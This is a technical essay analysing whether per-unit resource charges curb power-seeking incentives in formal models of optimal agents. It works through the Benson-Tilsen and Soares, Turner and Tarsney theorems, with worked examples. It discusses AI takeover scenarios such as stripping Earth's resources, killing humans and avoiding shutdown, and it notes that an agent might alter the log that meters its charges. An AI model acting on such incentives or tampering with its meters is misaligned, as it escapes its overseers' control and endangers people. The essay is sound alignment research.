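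The charge on writing the program applies once, while the savings continue for as long as there are tasks. In general, the longer the agent's horizon, the less a one-off charge deters it from acquiring a lasting resource. Suppose a durable unit adds v to the reward at every step, starting with the step at which the agent buys it. Its total discounted value is v/(1−γ), so a purchase charge deters the agent only if it is higher than that. With v = 0.01, the threshold is 0.1 at γ = 0.9, 1 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the value of even a small lasting yield eventually exceeds any fixed purchase charge.

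A charge on holding the unit applies at every step, as does the yield. The agent gains v − c per step, so it keeps the unit if v is above c and refuses it if below. The threshold is 0.01 at every discount factor.

Some agents maximise the average reward per step over an endless future, with no discounting. Gao notes that under this rule any finite total averages out to zero. A purchase charge on a single unit is finite, so even a charge of a billion has no effect on such an agent, while a holding charge keeps its full effect.

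Charges on use fall between these cases. If using a unit increases only the current task's reward, the agent compares that increase with c, and the horizon doesn't matter. If using units now saves units later, as with the program, the charge works like a one-off charge.

Economists convert between one-off and recurring prices with the user cost of capital, the amount that owning a machine costs a firm per period. Jorgenson and Siebert (1968), in *Optimal Capital Accumulation and Corporate Investment Behavior*, treat a firm that owns its machines as paying rent to itself. They show that a firm maximises its market value if, at each moment, it maximises its revenue minus its running costs and this implicit rent. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* derives the simplest version of the rent. With constant prices and no taxes, it is

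(interest rate + depreciation rate) × purchase price.

The agent's discount factor γ implies an interest rate of 1/γ − 1, which is about 1% per step at γ = 0.99 and 11% at γ = 0.9. The program takes 1,000 units of compute to acquire, so its rent is about 10 units per task at γ = 0.99 and 111 at γ = 0.9. A saving of 50 units exceeds the rent at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9. This comparison restates the payback condition, and c again drops out because both the rent and the saving are in units.

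Adding depreciation is useful because programs go out of date and machines break. If the program loses a fraction δ of its usefulness with each task, its rent at γ = 0.99 rises to about 1000(0.01 + δ) units, and it is no longer worthwhile once δ exceeds about 4%. Depreciation also limits the advantage that long horizons give to one-off purchases. If the durable unit loses 2% of its yield at each step, its total value can't exceed v/0.02, even as γ approaches 1. With v = 0.01, a purchase charge of 0.5 deters the agent over any horizon. An agent that could repair the unit with few resources would escape this limit.

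Jorgenson and Siebert also include changes in the price of machines, and note that rapidly rising prices encourage firms to use more capital. Designers who raise a charge in stages could produce the same effect. If the agent knows that a purchase charge will rise from c to c′ at the next step, it gains by buying every durable unit it will need then ahead of the rise, as long as γc′ > c. At γ = 0.99, a planned rise of 2% is enough. A holding charge gives the agent no reason to stock up before a rise, because units bought early also incur the higher charge.

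### Charges on time

Designers often subtract a fixed amount b for every step an agent takes, so that it doesn't dawdle. Such a charge increases the value of any resource that makes the agent faster. Suppose a job takes 100 steps on one processor and 100/n steps on n processors, and each processor carries a one-off charge of c. The total charge is 100b/n + cn, which is lowest at

n = √(100b/c).

If b and c are both 0.01, the agent acquires ten processors. If the designer raises b to 0.04, the agent acquires twenty. Only the ratio of b to c matters, so multiplying both charges by ten doesn't change the number of processors. If b were zero, the agent would need only one processor, except that discounting acts as a mild charge on delay.

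A charge on waiting also encourages agents to do work in advance. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had language models study a text before anyone asked about it. They counted each token produced while a user waits as ten tokens produced beforehand, because fast responses can be about ten times as expensive. With ten questions on the same text, preparation cut the average cost per question by up to a factor of 2.5. Under this weighting, a token of preparation is worthwhile if it saves more than a tenth of a token later. Preparation helped more when the questions were easy to predict from the text, which fits this condition because preparing for questions that nobody asks saves no tokens later.

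An agent that is charged b until the episode ends can also reduce its total charge by ending the episode sooner. Gao gives the example of a robot on a small grid with two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. A fifth of the robot's moves go sideways by accident. At a charge of 0.04 per step, the best policy takes the longer, safer route to the good exit. At charges between about 0.09 and 0.43, it takes the shortest route, despite some risk of falling into the bad exit. Above about 1.63, in much of the grid it heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the bad one. If each step instead earns a positive reward, the robot never leaves.

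Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general result of this kind for an optimal agent that knows its environment. They define death as receiving no further observations or rewards, which gives it a value of zero. If every reward is negative and some action leads to certain death, the agent takes such an action. If rewards are never negative and the agent can still earn something, it avoids certain death. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore make a self-preserving agent destroy itself. Adding a constant changed nothing in the one-shot purchases considered earlier because the agent received it exactly once whatever it did. Here the agent controls how many times the constant applies.

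The same effect causes practical problems in imitation learning, where an agent learns a reward function from demonstrations. If the learned reward is always negative, the agent ends episodes as soon as it can, which *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls "termination bias". *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a pair of small environments to detect this bias. Every step earns +1 in one and −1 in the other, and an algorithm biased toward stopping early does well only in the −1 environment.

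A holding charge can give an agent a reason to end the episode early if it can't get rid of its stock. With 200 units at a charge of 0.001 each, the agent loses 0.2 per step, so if it gains only 0.15 per step from its tasks, it does better to quit. Charges on purchase and use don't create this incentive by themselves, because the agent can always stop buying or using units and continue without being charged. A designer who wants speed without early quitting can make the charge stop only when the agent completes the task. If the agent gives up, the charge continues until a fixed deadline, so quitting doesn't reduce the total.

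### Resources that produce more of themselves

Some resources grow. Money earns interest, and a machine that can build copies of itself needs only one purchase to start. Suppose each unit adds v to the reward at every step and the stock grows by a fraction g per step. If the charge applies only to the first unit, that unit is worth

v / (1 − γ(1 + g))

as long as γ(1 + g) is below 1. At γ = 0.99, this is 100v without growth and about 198v with growth of half a percent per step. Once growth exceeds about 1.01% per step, the sum has no limit, and no finite charge on the first unit deters the agent. Bostrom's self-reproducing space probe would be a case of this, for as long as it had room to expand.

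The designer can prevent this by charging for every unit, including those that existing units produce. Each new unit then adds v/(1−γ) over its lifetime and incurs a charge of c when it is created. Every unit produces a net loss if c is above v/(1−γ) and a net gain if c is below it. Faster growth increases the total loss or gain but doesn't change the threshold, which for γ = 0.99 is 100v, the same as for a unit that never reproduces. With a holding charge on the whole stock, the threshold is v per step at any rate of growth. These thresholds hold only if the count includes the copies, and an agent that builds the copies itself may be the only party able to count them.

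Growth still weakens a holding charge when the agent is building up a stock for later use. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 and requires 1,000 units, which are worth nothing before the task. An agent that adds ten units per step for a hundred steps is charged for about 50,000 unit-steps, so a charge of 0.00002 per unit per step is enough to stop it. If the stock instead doubles at every step, half of the total charge falls on the final step, and the agent is charged for fewer than 2,000 unit-steps. Stopping it then takes a charge of about 0.0005, 25 times as high.

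Benson-Tilsen and Soares call investments that return more resources than they use "cheap lunches". Turner and colleagues compare actions that serve many objectives to the subject of turnpike theory, a branch of economics that studies which paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. In its classic results, an economy with a distant horizon spends most of its time near the path of fastest balanced growth, almost regardless of the mix of goods it is meant to end up with. A one-off charge on the first unit doesn't change how fast the stock grows afterward, so an agent that faces the charge still has the same reason to grow its stock as fast as it can.

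## A per-unit charge in the theorem that useful resources get taken

An agent can have a reason to take a place's resources even if it doesn't care what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a version of this claim, and one of their theorems allows for an agent with a limited objection to taking them, which a per-unit charge can supply. Their model is unusual in treating resources explicitly. Most later theorems on power-seeking, as Thorstad notes, build on the model of Turner and colleagues, which is about keeping options open.

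### Regions, resources and lunches

The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent chooses one action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on its current state and that action. The agent also has a pool of resources that it can allocate to the regions. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and each action may use them up, return them or produce new ones. The returned and new resources, along with any the agent left unallocated, form the pool for the next step. Technology can count as a resource, since a machine makes new actions available.

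The agent's utility is a sum over regions,

U(s) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. Earlier states don't count. The agent picks whichever feasible strategy has the highest U. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value in every state, and it then acts there only to get resources for use elsewhere. An action that produces no new resources is a null action.

A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that returns everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. If it needs no resources to start with, it is a free lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, because panels eventually return the energy used to make them. But their formal definition requires every action to return its inputs at the next step, so a panel that takes a year to return that energy wouldn't qualify, and neither would the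 coding agent's program that saves compute only on later tasks.

### What the theorems prove

Under Theorem 1, if the agent is indifferent to a region, and some optimal strategy leaves enough resources unused for a cheap lunch there, then there is also an optimal strategy that takes resources from the region. Taking them leaves the agent no worse off, though it may have no use for them.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which an agent that is indifferent to region i still has a reason to act there. Let u be the highest total the agent can reach in the other regions without resources from region i. Suppose some plan b for the other regions would reach a higher total, U(b), and a cheap lunch in region i would supply what b needs while using only resources that b leaves free. Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i. This is because combining b with the lunch gives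 U(b) plus the constant value of region i, while a strategy with only null actions there gets no resources from the region and so can reach at most u plus the same constant.

Theorem 3 drops the indifference. Let Δu be the difference between the highest and lowest values that Uᵢ can take. If U(b) > u + Δu, and the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold, every optimal strategy still takes resources from region i. The proof assumes the worst about the plan and the best about leaving the region alone:

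U(b) + min Uᵢ > u + Δu + min Uᵢ = u + max Uᵢ.

The left side is the least the agent can get from the plan and the lunch together. The right side is the most it can get without taking anything from region i.

### The charge as a bounded preference

Suppose a designer subtracts c from the agent's utility for every unit it takes from region i, which holds N units. If the region's state shows how many units are gone, the charge is itself a utility function on that region,

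Uᵢ = −c × (units taken from region i).

The agent's utility from the region runs from 0 when it takes nothing to −cN when it takes everything, so Δu = cN. Theorems 1 and 2 no longer apply for any positive c, because the agent is no longer indifferent to the region. Theorem 3 still applies whenever the region's resources would add more than cN to the agent's total utility elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares make an exception for agents whose utility function gives them a specific reason to leave resources alone. With a per-unit charge, we can calculate how strong that reason has to be.

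Utility depends only on the final state, so the charge works only if that state records what the agent took. If the region were a forest, an agent could fell it early, use the wood and let the trees grow back before the last step, and the final state would show no loss. The designer would have to include a permanent count of felled trees in the state. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) restates the model with utility added up over all steps. In that version, a missing unit would incur the charge again at every later step, and the bound Δu would have to be multiplied by the number of steps.

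A charge on holding resources doesn't fit the current model, because the pool belongs to no region and nothing in region i records how long the agent keeps a unit before spending it elsewhere. A charge on using resources does fit, but it falls on the regions where the agent spends them. The agent is still indifferent to the region it strips, so Theorem 2 applies with the charge already subtracted from U(b) and u.

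### The Bit Universe with a charge

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy world they call the Bit Universe. Every region has the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disordered). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

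They show that if region h has weight zero, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as h has bits, the agent burns all of h's bits or all but one. Suppose it left two unburned. If a 0 remained in a region it cares about, it could burn one bit of h and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained, it must have burned a bit in a region it cares about for energy. It could have burned one bit of h instead, then burned the other to set the saved bit to 1. In either case the agent could have had one more 1 in a region it cares about, so leaving two bits of h unburned is not optimal.

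Now suppose the agent is charged c for each bit it burns in region h, but nothing for bits it burns in three other regions. Region h has 30 bits, none of them X. The other three have weights 3, 2 and 1, and each has ten 0s and twenty bits that are already X.

If the agent leaves h alone, it has 30 zeros. It burns the 15 least valuable, ten of weight 1 and five of weight 2, and uses the energy to turn the other 15 into 1s. Those give it 10 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 40. If it also burns ten bits of h, it can turn the five bits of weight 2 into 1s instead of burning them, for a total of 50. If it burns all 30 bits of h, it can do the same with the ten bits of weight 1, for a total of 60.

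| Bits burned in h | Own bits burned | Utility before the charge | Net at c = 0.3 | Net at c = 0.9 | Net at c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 47 | 41 | 38 |
| 30 | 0 | 60 | 51 | 33 | 24 |

Rescuing a bit of weight w takes two bits of h, so a single bit of h is worthless alone, and a rescue is worthwhile when w > 2c. Bits of weight 1 are worth rescuing when c is below 0.5, and bits of weight 2 when c is below 1. The agent burns 30 bits of h at charges below 0.5, 10 at charges between 0.5 and 1, and none above 1. At exactly 0.5 or 1, it is indifferent between the neighbouring amounts.

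The threshold is as low as 1 because the agent can burn its own low-value bits instead of taking energy from h. Turning a 0 of weight 3 into a 1 is worth 3, so an agent whose only source of energy was h would accept a charge of up to 3 for the bit that made the change possible.

The condition in Theorem 3 is sufficient for the agent to take resources, but not necessary. The gain from h is at most 60 − 40 = 20, and Δu is 30c. At c = 0.3, Δu is 9, so the theorem applies and the agent must burn at least one bit of h. At c = 0.9, Δu is 27, which exceeds the gain, so the theorem doesn't apply. But the agent still burns ten bits, for a gain of 10 and a total charge of 9. The condition fails whenever c is at least 2/3, but the agent keeps burning bits of h until c reaches 1.

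The gap arises because Δu covers the whole region, while the agent may take only part of it. cN grows with the size of the region, even if the agent wants only a few units. Replacing Δu with the charge that the plan would incur sharpens the theorem for a charge and gives the threshold condition from the one-shot purchases, with W(0) = 40, W(10) = 50 and W(30) = 60.

The charge also leads to an outcome that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's version of the Bit Universe rules out. They conclude that whatever the agent's values are, "it does not leave region h alone." If h has weight zero, the agent burns it for energy. If h has a positive weight, the agent turns nearly all of its bits into 1s or burns them. In their version, an agent's values can differ only in the weights it puts on 1s, and no choice of weights makes the original state of a mixed region the best one. With a charge on burning of c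 = 1.2, the original state is the best one, so the agent leaves all 30 bits as it found them.

This matters for Thorstad's objection that somebody has to set the weights, and that designers could give the human region a large one. A large weight would stop the agent from draining the region for the benefit of others, but it would also give the agent a reason to remake the region according to its own idea of improvement. A charge on burning gives the agent no such reason, but if the agent already has one, the charge won't stop it from remaking the region with energy from elsewhere.

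### One ledger for every region

A designer may prefer to keep a single ledger of everything the agent takes in all regions. Taken literally, this breaks the model's assumption that each region's next state depends only on what the agent does there, because the ledger's next entry depends on what the agent does in every region.

A linear charge needs no common ledger. The charge on the total equals the sum of the charges on the regional counts, so each region can record its own count. Operations researchers use the same step. In *Dynamic Driver Allocation Under Latent Demand Regimes* (2026), several stores share a limited number of drivers. Setting a price λ per driver reduces a store's reward by λ*a* when it takes *a* drivers, and each store's problem can then be solved separately. *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026) describes the same method for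 systems linked by several shared limits, where a price on each limit splits the problem into independent parts.

If the charge isn't proportional to the total, the agent's utility can't be split into separate regional utilities. Suppose the first twenty units are free. Whether a unit from h incurs a charge then depends on how much the agent has taken elsewhere. Theorem 3 no longer applies as stated, but a cruder version of its proof still works. If the agent is otherwise indifferent to h and the total charge can never exceed D, the agent takes something from h whenever the gain from doing so exceeds D.

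Even a linear ledger changes the threshold for taking resources, because it also charges the agent for using its substitutes. Suppose the charge is c for every bit the Bit Universe agent burns, in any region. Rescuing one of its own bits still takes two bits of h, which adds 2c, but it avoids the charge of c for burning the agent's own bit. The net charge is c, so the rescue is worthwhile when w > c instead of w > 2c.

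| Charge c | Bits burned in h, charge on h only | Fewest bits burned in h at any optimum, charge everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The charge needed to protect h doubles from 1 to 2 when it applies everywhere instead of on h alone. At c = 1.5, a charge on h alone keeps the agent out of h, but with the same charge everywhere the agent takes at least ten bits from it. A designer who wants to protect one region does better to charge more there than elsewhere.

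### What it takes to leave a region alone

Without a charge, an agent has reason to leave resources alone only if something else outweighs their value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that anyone who expects a powerful agent with no preferences about humans to leave them alone must argue that stripping their region would use more resources than it yields. They find this implausible for the Earth. Each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre of land surface holds another 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter. They add that richer sources elsewhere wouldn't necessarily spare the Earth, since the agent could use both. Soares makes the same argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he asks whether the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to extract.

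Extraction uses up resources, so an action that takes more energy than it yields leaves the agent with no net gain. A charge doesn't change the net gain in resources, but it lowers the agent's utility for taking them. A per-unit charge also grows with the amount taken, so a region's richness alone doesn't make it harder to protect.

Richer sources elsewhere do matter once there is a charge. Suppose the Bit Universe contains a second region of 30 unburned bits that the agent doesn't care about and can burn without a charge. The agent can use energy from that region to turn all its own 0s into 1s. The bits of h then add nothing, so any positive charge is enough to protect them. The charge only has to exceed what h's energy adds to the energy the agent can get elsewhere. An agent that could always use more energy would still gain from h, so a tiny charge might not be enough to stop it.

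In a comment on Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that an AI with access to the rest of the universe could increase its resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion by killing humans. Even a tiny preference for sparing them would then outweigh the gain. In the terms of Theorem 3, U(b) − u is so small that almost any Δu would exceed it. Soares replied that the essay was about an AI with no such preference, and that giving an AI even a slight one is nearly as hard as the whole alignment problem.

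*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that keeping humans alive would probably cost an AI less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A commenter objects that a billionth of the reachable galaxies might still be an entire galaxy, which could be worth a great deal to the agent. Whether that loss is "slight" depends on how the agent's utility is scaled. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and rises in proportion to the galaxies the agent gets, a billionth of them adds only a billionth to its utility, and a total charge of 0.001 is more than enough to protect them. If the agent instead earns 1 for each galaxy, the same charge is a thousand times too small to protect one.

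### The limits of the model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their agent is more or less omniscient. It knows the laws of physics, it finds the best of all feasible strategies, and the outcome of each action is certain. They still expect a powerful agent that only approximates this ideal to strip a region if it could figure out how, but the model can't predict when a particular limited agent would begin. Nor can it predict how such an agent would respond to a charge. The agent may burn the bits of h at c = 1.2 because it overestimates their worth, or leave them alone even at c = 0 because it never discovers how to burn them.

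They acknowledge that the division into regions is also artificial, because physics has no such boundaries. In the model, regions influence one another only through the agent's pool of resources, so the inhabitants of h can't retaliate elsewhere. Sienicki and Sienicki note that real acquisition can provoke responses that reduce its value. Those responses would work like an additional charge, though probably not a linear one. Tarsney objects more generally that a theorem with such specific rules about regions and resources gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

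The model also keeps the agent separate from its environment, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares call unsatisfactory. The charge works largely because of this separation. The agent's utility depends directly on the true state of h, and a burned bit stays an X permanently, so the agent can't burn a bit without incurring the charge. A real agent's charge would be based on a meter or log in the same world as the agent, and the agent might lose less by changing the log than by leaving the bits alone.

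## A per-unit charge in theorems about most reward functions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from one agent with a known utility function. Turner and colleagues ask what optimal agents do under most reward functions, for an observer who may not know which one a given agent has. Their theorems compare how many futures the agent can still reach after each action, so resources matter only if we assume that an agent with more of them can reach more futures. A charge doesn't affect what the agent can reach, so the theorems stay true when a designer adds one, but they no longer describe agents that are charged for resources.

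### Visits and POWER

Turner and colleagues describe a policy by its visit distribution, which lists the expected number of visits to each state, with a visit after t steps counting as γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, an agent that moves straight to an end state and stays there makes one visit to its starting state and nine discounted visits to the end state. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of discounted visits times reward. The agent's options at a state are the visit distributions available from it. Changing the reward function can change which option is best, but it can't add or remove options.

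The POWER of a state is the best value the agent can reach from it, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the optimal value at s under the reward function R, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control the reward of its current state, and the factor in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A state the agent can never leave then has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent must move in one step to one of n end states has a POWER of n/(n + 1), the average value of the largest of n such rewards.

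A charge creates a difference between gross and net POWER, just as it does between gross and net value. If the agent pays c per step in each of the n end states, its gross POWER is still n/(n + 1), but its net POWER is n/(n + 1) − c. With three such states and c = 0.25, net POWER is 0.5, the same as with a single free end state. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that POWER is not just a count of resources or actions, and that having more of it does not necessarily help with every objective.

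### Swapping rewards

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left leads to one end state, where it holds no resources. Going right leads to one of three end states, and it holds one unit in each. If a reward function makes the left state best, swapping that state's reward with the reward of one particular state on the right makes going right optimal. This swap pairs each reward function that favours left with its own reward function that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left.

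The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions you can get by rearranging its rewards among the states. The rewards 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 can be arranged among the four end states in 24 ways. The left state has the reward of 1 in six of them, so going right is optimal in the other 18, or three quarters.

Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for "most" reward functions when, in every orbit, at least as many arrangements strictly satisfy it as strictly satisfy its reverse. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half. The definition also counts every arrangement equally, although they acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

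Their Proposition 6.9 generalises the fork. Suppose that swapping labels within some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available after action a′ into one available after action a. Then a is optimal for most reward functions at any discount factor, provided that the agent can enter the states on either branch only by taking one of these two actions at the fork. If the agent also can't return to the fork after a′, then a tends to lead to states with more POWER. Turner and colleagues admit that few environments have the exact symmetry this requires.

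Theorem 6.13 applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise average reward per step. For them, only the long-run share of time in each state matters. If one set of long-run patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither set shares states with the agent's other worthwhile options, then most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. It follows that such agents tend not to settle permanently in any one given state, and shutdown is usually a state of that kind. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies by going left ends in one final state, while thousands of others lie in other directions, so most reward functions make it optimal not to go left. (Most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.)

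Turner and colleagues get from avoiding shutdown to acquiring resources by conjecturing that, with γ close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also describe an environment where going to a high-POWER state is a detour for most reward functions. POWER is a mean, so a few reward functions with very large gains can raise it even when the typical one gains nothing.

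### Where the charge goes

Suppose the agent at the fork pays c = 0.15 per step in each of the three states on the right. The charge changes the rewards but not the environment, so it preserves every symmetry the theorems need. If the left state is worth 1 and the others 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the rewards after the charge are 1, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. The theorem still applies to these four numbers, and going right is optimal in three quarters of their arrangements among the four states.

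But if the first two numbers are swapped, the left state gives 0.75, which is 0.9 minus the charge, and the first state on the right gives the full 1. The charge now falls on the state without resources, so the agent is charged for *declining* one of the resources. A designer who charges for resources would not build such an agent.

To learn about agents that do pay for resources, we have to rearrange the task rewards first and then subtract the charge from the states on the right. For the same four task rewards, the results are:

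| Charge c | Share of arrangements in which acquiring is optimal |
|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 3/4 |
| 0.15 | 1/2 |
| 0.25 | 1/4 |
| above 0.3 | 0 |

The swapping argument fails at a charge of 0.15 because some reward functions that favour left have partners that also favour left. Suppose the left state has a task reward of 0.9 and the best state on the right has a task reward of 1. The right state gives 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 after the charge, so the agent goes left. If the two states swap task rewards, the left state gives 1, and the agent still goes left.

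Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, state explicitly the missing condition that each rearrangement in the proof must belong to the set of reward functions under consideration. Charged reward functions meet this condition when a swap exchanges two states with the same charge, but not when it exchanges a state with resources for one without. The theorem can therefore still compare equally charged options. Suppose two laboratories each take five units to run, and the first offers three possible projects while the second offers only one. At any per-unit charge, at least as many task rewards favour the first laboratory as the second.

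No general result about agents under a per-unit charge can replace the theorem, because "most" requires a majority in every orbit and each orbit has its own reward scale. A charge of 0.15 would change nothing if the four task rewards were a hundred times as large, and would stop all acquisition if they were a tenth as large.

The agent at the fork is charged at every step, so this is a holding charge. A one-off purchase charge has no effect on an agent that maximises average reward, so Theorem 6.13 applies in full to agents that are charged only once.

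### What share of reward functions still favour acquisition

A probability distribution over rewards gives a definite answer. Suppose there is one free end state and n end states that each carry a charge of c, and that all the task rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the free state is worth x, acquiring is optimal when at least one of the n others is worth more than x + c. The chance of that is 1 − (x + c)ⁿ when x is below 1 − c, and zero otherwise. Averaging over x gives

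P(acquiring is optimal) = (1 − c) − (1 − cⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1).

| End states with resources | c = 0 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 3% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 10 | 91% | 66% | 41% | 16% |
| 100 | 99% | 74% | 49% | 24% |

As the number of options grows, the share of these reward functions for which acquiring resources is optimal approaches 100% with no charge, but only 1 − c with a charge of c. Extra options make it more likely that one of them is nearly perfect, but a nearly perfect option is worth only about 1 − c after the charge, and the free state is worth more than that with probability c. At a charge of 0.5, the share stays below half however many options the resources open up.

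This limit depends on rewards having a maximum. If rewards instead follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, very high rewards are rare but possible. With 100 charged states and a charge of 1, acquiring is then optimal for about 97% of reward functions, compared with 49% in the uniform case when the charge also equals the average reward. Adding charged states keeps raising the best available reward under the exponential distribution, so the share approaches 100% at any fixed charge.

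Turner and Tadepalli show that the swapping argument also applies to agents that aren't optimal, if rearranging the rewards or other settings that guide them can redirect their choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. They call this property retargetability. One retargetable agent is a satisficer, which picks at random among all the options that reach some threshold.

A satisficer responds to a charge differently from an optimal agent. Suppose the free state, on the left, is worth 1, the three states on the right are worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 before the charge, and the threshold is 0.6. An optimal agent goes left even without a charge. Without a charge, the satisficer accepts all four states, so it acquires resources three times out of four. A charge of 0.15 pushes only the last state below the threshold, so the satisficer still acquires resources two times out of three. It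 stops only if c is above 0.3, which puts all three states on the right below the threshold.

### Rewards built from features

Designers usually give a weight to each feature they reward, such as points scored or items held, rather than choosing a separate reward for every state. It then makes more sense to rearrange the weights among the features than the rewards among the states.

The choice of features can greatly change the result. If an agent has one way to die and a thousand ways to survive, rearranging rewards among the states favours survival by a thousand to one. But if the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, there are two weights to rearrange, and survival is optimal in one of the two arrangements.

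Turner and Tadepalli discuss a reward of this kind in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other treasure. Their reward adds a fixed amount for each item the agent has at the end, such as 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. The first room contains a key, and an agent that can explore three more rooms can also get a sword. By their account, it could finish with either item, both or neither. If both weights are positive, it does best to take both, so it leaves the first room whichever item is worth more.

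A per-unit charge subtracts c for each item the agent has at the end. At c = 1, the sword is worth 4 and the key 1, and the agent still takes both. At c = 3, they are worth 2 and −1, so it leaves the room and takes only the sword. If the designer swaps the weights, it takes only the key and stays. At c = 6, it takes neither under either arrangement. As c rises across these three values, the share of arrangements in which the agent leaves the room falls from all to half to none.

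Here both items carry the same charge, c, so every arrangement of the weights describes an agent that is charged c per item, and the closure condition holds. If only keys carried a charge, swapping the net weights would move it to swords, and the problem from the fork would return.

If every net weight is negative, rearranging the weights leaves them all negative. Suppose an agent plays *StarCraft*, a strategy game in which players gather minerals and gas to build armies, and its reward is a weighted sum of the resources it has at the end. If all the weights are negative, the agent does best by getting rid of its resources and gathering no more, and it is indifferent to losing the game.

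A single positive weight can restore the incentive to acquire. If gas has a positive weight and minerals a negative one, the agent gathers as much gas as it can. To do this, it has to stay in the game and mine minerals for the buildings that extract gas. The negative weight hardly discourages mining because it applies only to the agent's final stock, which excludes minerals already spent. A charge on each unit mined would include those minerals, but it would stop the agent only if the total charge exceeded the value of the gas they make possible.

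*Minecraft*, a game about mining and building, gives a similar case. Suppose the reward puts one weight on the amount of iron ore and another on the amount of coal in chests within 100 blocks of the starting point after two in-game days. If both weights are negative, the agent leaves those chests empty, though it has no reason to avoid using a chest 101 blocks away. If either weight is positive, a capable agent stays alive and mines.

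Most useful agents resemble the *StarCraft* player with one positive weight. The programming agent's reward, for example, has a positive weight on solved tasks and a negative weight on compute.

An agent with only negative weights may still acquire resources if it can't easily dispose of what it has. A *StarCraft* player that starts with a huge stock might put up more buildings to spend it faster, and might attack an opponent who could interfere. In suicide chess, where players try to lose all their pieces, the first half of a game can look much like ordinary chess, because a player needs a strong position to force the opponent to capture.

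### Utilities over actions

The result no longer holds if an agent can care about its own actions in arbitrary ways. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, green or red, at each of four steps. If it presses green first, it acquires a resource, and each of the eight possible sequences of later presses produces a different sequence of images on a screen. If it presses red first, the screen stays blank whatever it presses later.

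If the agent cares only about what appears on the screen, eight outcomes are possible after green and one after red. Acquiring is then optimal in eight ninths of the arrangements of any nine distinct utilities. If its utility can also depend on the presses, each first press leads to eight distinct histories. Swapping the utilities of the two sets of histories turns every utility function that favours green into one that favours red, so the share drops to half.

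Arbitrary utilities over actions reduce the share to half because they reward acquisition as often as they penalise it. A charge instead penalises the same action by the same amount under every task reward, so this result doesn't show that a charge removes the general incentive to acquire resources. If pressing the green button carries a charge of c, and the nine screen outcomes have independent uniform rewards, the formula above applies with n = 8. Acquiring is optimal for 89% of task rewards at no charge, 64% at a charge of 0.25 and 39% at a charge of 0.5. Unlike arbitrary utilities over actions, a charge can push the share below half.

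### Larger sets of lotteries

Tarsney avoids assumptions about states and steps by considering a "random agent" with a utility function over final outcomes. This function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no utility function, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. If one option offers all the lotteries of another and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the larger option, and does so with probability 1 if the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction.

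Real options are seldom related in these ways, so Tarsney also considers weaker relations, in which one option only has to offer a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries. The random agent is then at least as likely to choose the first option as the second. If the first option also offers lotteries outside the copy, the agent is more likely to choose the first.

Any charge on purchase breaks the inclusion for the same reason it breaks the free-options result. With the charge, solving a task with ten purchased units and solving it with none count as different outcomes. An agent that has bought the units can no longer reach the second outcome, so neither set of lotteries contains the other.

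The result for relabelled copies still holds, because we can match each outcome with a purchase to its counterpart without one. But it relies on treating all outcomes alike, which makes agents that like buying for its own sake as common as agents that dislike it. Tarsney uses this symmetry to argue that convergence may hold even if some agents are intrinsically averse to power, since an observer who knows nothing about their preferences should expect attraction to power just as often. A designer who has installed a charge, unlike that observer, knows that the agent leans against buying.

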